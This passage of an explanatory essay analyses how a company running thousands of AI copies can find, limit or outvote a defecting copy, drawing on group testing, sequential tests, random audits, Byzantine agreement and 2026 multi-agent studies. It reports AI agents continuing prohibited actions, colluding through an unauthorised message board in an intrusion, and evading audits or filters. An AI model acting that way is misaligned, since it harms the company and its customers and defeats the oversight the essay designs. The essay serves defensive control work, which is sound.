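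The last row of the table assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a copy with a strange but legitimate assignment may look guilty in both tests. If the reader wrongly condemned 10% of the cooperative copies that the first test flagged, the company would lose ten cooperative copies per sweep, as many as if the reader had examined every copy.

### Testing copies in groups

Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed a cheaper way to screen American military recruits for syphilis. A laboratory would mix blood samples from several men and test the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each member. With N people in groups of n, of whom a share p are infected, the expected number of tests is

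N / n + N × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Finding one impostor among 10,000 copies by testing them in groups of 100 takes about 200 tests: 100 for the groups and 100 for the members of the group that fails. Group testing saves fewer tests as defects become more common. Dorfman calculated that the best group size cuts the number of tests by 80% when 1% of people are infected, but by only 1% when 30% are.

The method also requires that testing a group be easier than testing its members separately. A company could meet this condition by routing the internet traffic of 100 copies through one gateway. If cooperative copies never contact unapproved addresses, a single connection to one shows that the group contains a defector, however many cooperative copies share the gateway. Syphilis tests could similarly detect an infected sample even after it was heavily diluted.

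Group tests work poorly if cooperative copies also do the suspicious thing occasionally. Pooling n copies adds up their random variation, which divides d' by the square root of n. A copy that sends 30 extra emails may have a d' of 3 when tested alone but only 0.3 in a group of 100. The fault can also disappear from the joint output, for example if the 99 cooperative copies outvote the defector. And if all the copies share a flaw that the test reveals, every group fails and the company runs 10,100 tests instead of 10,000.

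Overlapping groups can save time. If the company arranges its copies in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns and tests every row and column, it again needs 200 tests but can run them all at once. The impostor is where the failing row and column cross. With two impostors, there may be four candidates, which the company has to test individually. *FedGT* (2023) uses overlapping groups to find malicious participants in federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without revealing their data. The server receives only each group's combined contribution and uses a decoding step to identify which participants to remove.

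### When to stop watching a copy

If each observation provides only weak evidence, the company also has to decide how long to watch each copy. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for this during the Second World War. The detector keeps the same running total of log likelihood ratios as before, but starts it at zero whatever the base rate. It rejects the copy if the total reaches an upper limit, clears it if the total reaches a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching. The limits depend on the error rates the company will accept:

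upper limit = ln((1 − miss rate) / false alarm rate)

lower limit = ln(miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate))

For a miss rate of 5% and one false alarm per 10,000 cooperative copies, the limits are about 9.2 and −3.0. With d' = 1, the detector clears a typical cooperative copy after six or seven observations and rejects a typical impostor after about 17. A test with the same error rates and a fixed number of observations would need 29 for every copy. Across 10,000 copies, Wald's rule needs fewer than 70,000 observations instead of 290,000. Most of the reduction comes from clearing cooperative copies early, so it is largest when impostors are rare.

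Clearing copies early is risky if their behavior can change. A defector that behaved well for its first seven observations would probably escape further checks, and so would a copy that started defecting after reading a malicious page the next day. The company can reset a cleared copy's total to zero and keep watching, but that brings back many of the checks that early clearance avoided.

### What random audits can rule out

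If the company audits m of its N copies at random, the audit includes a lone impostor with probability m/N. Auditing 100 of the 10,000 copies gives a 1% chance, and a 95% chance requires auditing 9,500. If the company draws a fresh random sample of 100 copies every day, it takes 100 days on average to reach the impostor. Working through a shuffled list at the same rate takes 50 days on average and never more than 100, but a copy that learns how the list works can predict that it won't be audited again for a while after it passes.

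A sample with no impostors can still leave many in the deployment. Dorfman wrote that inspecting a sample "will clearly not suffice" when the aim is to remove every defective unit. If a share p of copies are impostors, the chance that n checks find none is about e^(−np), which is 5% when np is about 3. After n clean checks, the company can therefore be 95% confident only that the share is below about 3/n. For 300 clean checks, that limit is 1%, or 100 impostors among the 10,000 copies. These figures assume that an audit always recognises an impostor.

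Random audits are much better at revealing a strong tendency that all the copies share. If each run has a one in five chance of misbehaviour, as with Mythos 5 in AISI's test, 14 independent audits have a 96% chance of including at least one bad run.

### Agreement despite traitors

Since none of these methods is certain to find a lone defector, the company may want teams that work correctly even with one in them. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied the hardest version of this problem, in which a faulty component can do anything, including send conflicting messages to other components. In their example, generals surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal,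 that order must be the one he sent.

Three generals can't do this if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which.

Four generals can agree despite one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard from the commander, then follows the majority of the three reports he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the loyal ones each have two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same choice. In general, the smallest group that can agree despite f traitors has 3f + 1 participants, so 10,000 copies could tolerate 3,333 defectors. But the number of messages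 grows quickly, from nine for four generals and one traitor to 156 for seven generals and two traitors. The company would therefore use small groups.

If the generals can sign their messages unforgeably, they can tolerate any number of traitors. The lieutenants can catch a commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" by comparing their orders. Signatures don't reveal a defecting copy's intentions, but they can show that it told its teammates different things. A trusted program that collects the votes also prevents a copy from doing this, and then three voters are enough to outvote one defector.

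The copies can agree on a bad decision. Lamport and colleagues note that if the input is meaningless, their method ensures only that every participant uses the same meaningless input. Voting on results also assumes that every working processor produces the same output from the same input. Copies of a language model often don't, so the company should have them vote on something simple, such as whether to approve a payment.

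### When too many copies fail together

The guarantee holds only if at most f participants fail. Suppose a group of four copies can tolerate one defector, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of defecting. If they defect independently, the chance that two or more defect is about one in 17 million. But if one in 100 of these defections comes from an exploit that makes all four defect at once, that chance rises to about one in a million. Even a small proportion of shared failures can therefore account for most of the risk.

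Discussion makes copies with similar biases more alike. In the experiments of *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), 25 agents with different personas, all running the same model, discussed contested topics for ten rounds. The variation in their opinions halved, and three strategies for preserving disagreement mostly delayed this by about one round. If copies vote, they should therefore vote before they discuss.

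Defection can also spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model configurations on 20 tasks with simulated tools. Agents took a prohibited action 0% to 5% of the time on ordinary tasks, but 40% to 95% of the time when they took over work in which an earlier agent had already begun something prohibited. The latter rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked directly for the same harmful act. The researchers used a modified model to write the earlier agent's part and did not observe defection spreading from agent to agent unaided.

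Wu and colleagues also cite an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood into an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board with about 1,200 participants, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. A group of 1,200 can tolerate at most 399 traitors.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to language-model agents, partly because the number of compromised agents can change as an attack spreads, and partly because the agents' behaviour is random and hard to verify. The second reason is weaker, because a fixed program can apply the agreement rule to the agents' answers.

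### Why agents need a fixed rule

AI agents that simply talk until they agree do not achieve what is theoretically possible. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 copies of a small model to settle on a number that one of them had started with. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without a traitor succeeded, and larger groups did worse. The better of the two models tested succeeded 75.4% of the time when its instructions did not mention traitors and 59.1% when they included a warning that there might be some, so a warning again harmed an honest team.

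Adding even one traitor to eight honest agents made success much rarer. The traitors rarely got the group to accept a wrong number, but they kept it from finishing in time. For a company, a stalled team is usually less dangerous than a wrong decision and easier to notice.

A simple filter largely solves this problem. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave 15 honest copies of a small Llama model a similar task. With two traitors added, the theory guarantees that agreement is possible, but the copies agreed in only 0% to 80% of trials, depending on how randomly the model chose its words. When a program removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before each copy saw the rest, the copies agreed in every trial. Removing six from each end also worked with four, two or no traitors, so the company would need only an upper limit on their number. However, each setting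 had only ten trials, and the traitors proposed extreme numbers, which were easy to filter out. A traitor that stayed within the honest range could evade the filter.

Written answers have no highest and lowest values to remove, so the method in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) has each agent score its neighbours' answers and ignore the worst ones. The paper compares this with an earlier method that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence, which is a poor signal because an impostor can easily claim it. Each team had four strong agents, two weak ones and an adversary that always claimed complete confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% under the earlier method but stayed at about 70% when they used their own scores.

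The earlier method comes from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports that teams of seven often answered correctly even with six "malicious" members. This does not contradict the classical limit, which concerns the worst possible behaviour. The malicious members were mostly weaker models, and each task had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models got them right and weak ones did not. The result is therefore better evidence about incompetent teammates than about deceptive ones.

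### Where the defector sits

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a faulty member hurt hierarchical teams the least. Across all team structures, scores fell by 22.6 points on coding tasks but only 4.7 on translation, where a small error does less damage.

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of structure and position. Five copies of one model predicted facts about people, such as whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers replaced some copies' answers with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, added a sexist justification, and counted how many later decisions changed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most.

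| Structure | Answers replaced | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All copies read one another | Four of the five copies | 12% |
| Each copy reads three others | Four of the five copies | 10% |
| Star | The central copy | 27% of the outer copies' decisions |
| Star | All four outer copies | 13.5% of the central copy's decisions |
| Chain | The first copy | 25% of the next copy's decisions |
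| Chain | The second copy | 32% of the next copy's decisions |

In the first two structures, replacing the answers of one to three copies had little effect. In the star, replacing the answers of one to three outer copies changed almost none of the central copy's decisions. But the affected copies answered normally again in later rounds, so the experiment measured the effect of one false message, and a persistent defector could do more harm.

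A hierarchy such as the star can be the safest or the most dangerous structure, depending on which copy is faulty. A central copy that compares several answers protects the team from a faulty worker, but the team has no protection if the central copy itself is faulty. Huang and colleagues likewise found that coding teams did worse when the faulty agent assigned the work than when it carried it out. The company should therefore direct more of its checks to copies that coordinate others or take the last step before an action. If 100 of the 10,000 copies have such jobs, reading all their logs at $50 per copy costs $5,000.

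Connecting more copies helps only if they have the information to correct one another. *MESA* (2026) measured how often an attacker succeeded by corrupting a single communication channel. In a customer-service task, the average success rate was about 35% in chains and 10% in densely connected teams. In a debate task, it was at most 7%. The debaters all knew the question, whereas each customer-service agent held different facts, so a supervisor could not check a corrupted report.

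*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested a fully connected team in which each honest agent had only part of the evidence about a news story. One malicious member introduced false information, and 58.9% of the team's final reports contained it. The model, GPT-4.1, recognised every falsehood when it had the complete article. A company that wants its copies to outvote a defector should therefore give each voter all the evidence, even if that means paying for every voter to read the same material.

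A different model may also help. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate hard maths problems. The table shows how often at least one honest agent ended the debate with a wrong answer on problems that every honest agent had answered correctly at first.

| Team | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest copies | 13.6% | 8.7% |
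| Two honest copies, one adversarial copy | 30.8% | 9.1% |
| One honest copy, one adversarial copy, one honest agent of another model | 6.1% | 5.4% |

Diversity may not fully explain the improvement, because the newcomer, gpt-oss-120b, seems to have been much better at these problems than Llama. When it replaced one copy in a team without an adversary, the honest agents' final accuracy rose from 42% to 71%. The last row also counts the newcomer's own answers, so part of the improvement may come from the newcomer being harder to mislead rather than from better protection for the remaining copy.

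### Finding, limiting or outvoting

The company can look for a defector, limit what any copy can do, or require other copies to approve an action. Which of these it should rely on depends on how much harm one undetected copy can do and whether that harm is reversible.

If the harm is reversible, finding the defector late may be good enough. Suppose a copy enters wrong data in customer records, and correcting a day's errors costs $200. Testing the copies in groups once a month, with 200 tests at $10 each, costs $2,000 and limits the loss to about $6,000, assuming that the errors show up in each group's output. Auditing 100 random copies a day, also at $10 each, costs about $30,000 a month and would probably take longer to find the defector. Having two more copies repeat all the work would triple the company's computing bill to prevent a loss of a few thousand dollars.

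Payout limits restrict losses even if the company never finds the defector. If no copy can pay out more than $500 a day, a defector that goes undetected for 100 days can steal at most $50,000. But if an exploit made all 10,000 copies defect, they could steal $5 million in a day without any of them exceeding its limit, so the company also needs a limit on their combined payouts.

Limits on communication also need testing. Wu and colleagues examined software that runs agents in separate containers and found that one widely used setup let a container read data from another over a shared network. Switching off the receiving container's network access blocked this.

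Finding the defector afterwards is of little use if it has already published customer data or destroyed the only backup. The company has to prevent such actions, either by withholding permission or by requiring approval. If 1% of actions are irreversible, two other agents judge each one, and judging an action takes about as much work as performing it, approval adds only about 2% to the total work. The approvers should not read everything the first agent read, and at least one should run a different model.

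They should also check the action itself rather than the first copy's description of it. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which a false comment that a bug had been fixed led all six of their systems to accept the faulty code.

A delay can make some otherwise irreversible actions reversible. If a deleted backup remains recoverable for 30 days, the company has that long to find the copy that deleted it. Auditing 100 random copies a day would reach that copy in that time only 26% of the time, while a single two-stage sweep at the error rates above would catch it 94% of the time for about $6,000. Delay does not help with a leak, because the company cannot recall data that has reached an outsider.
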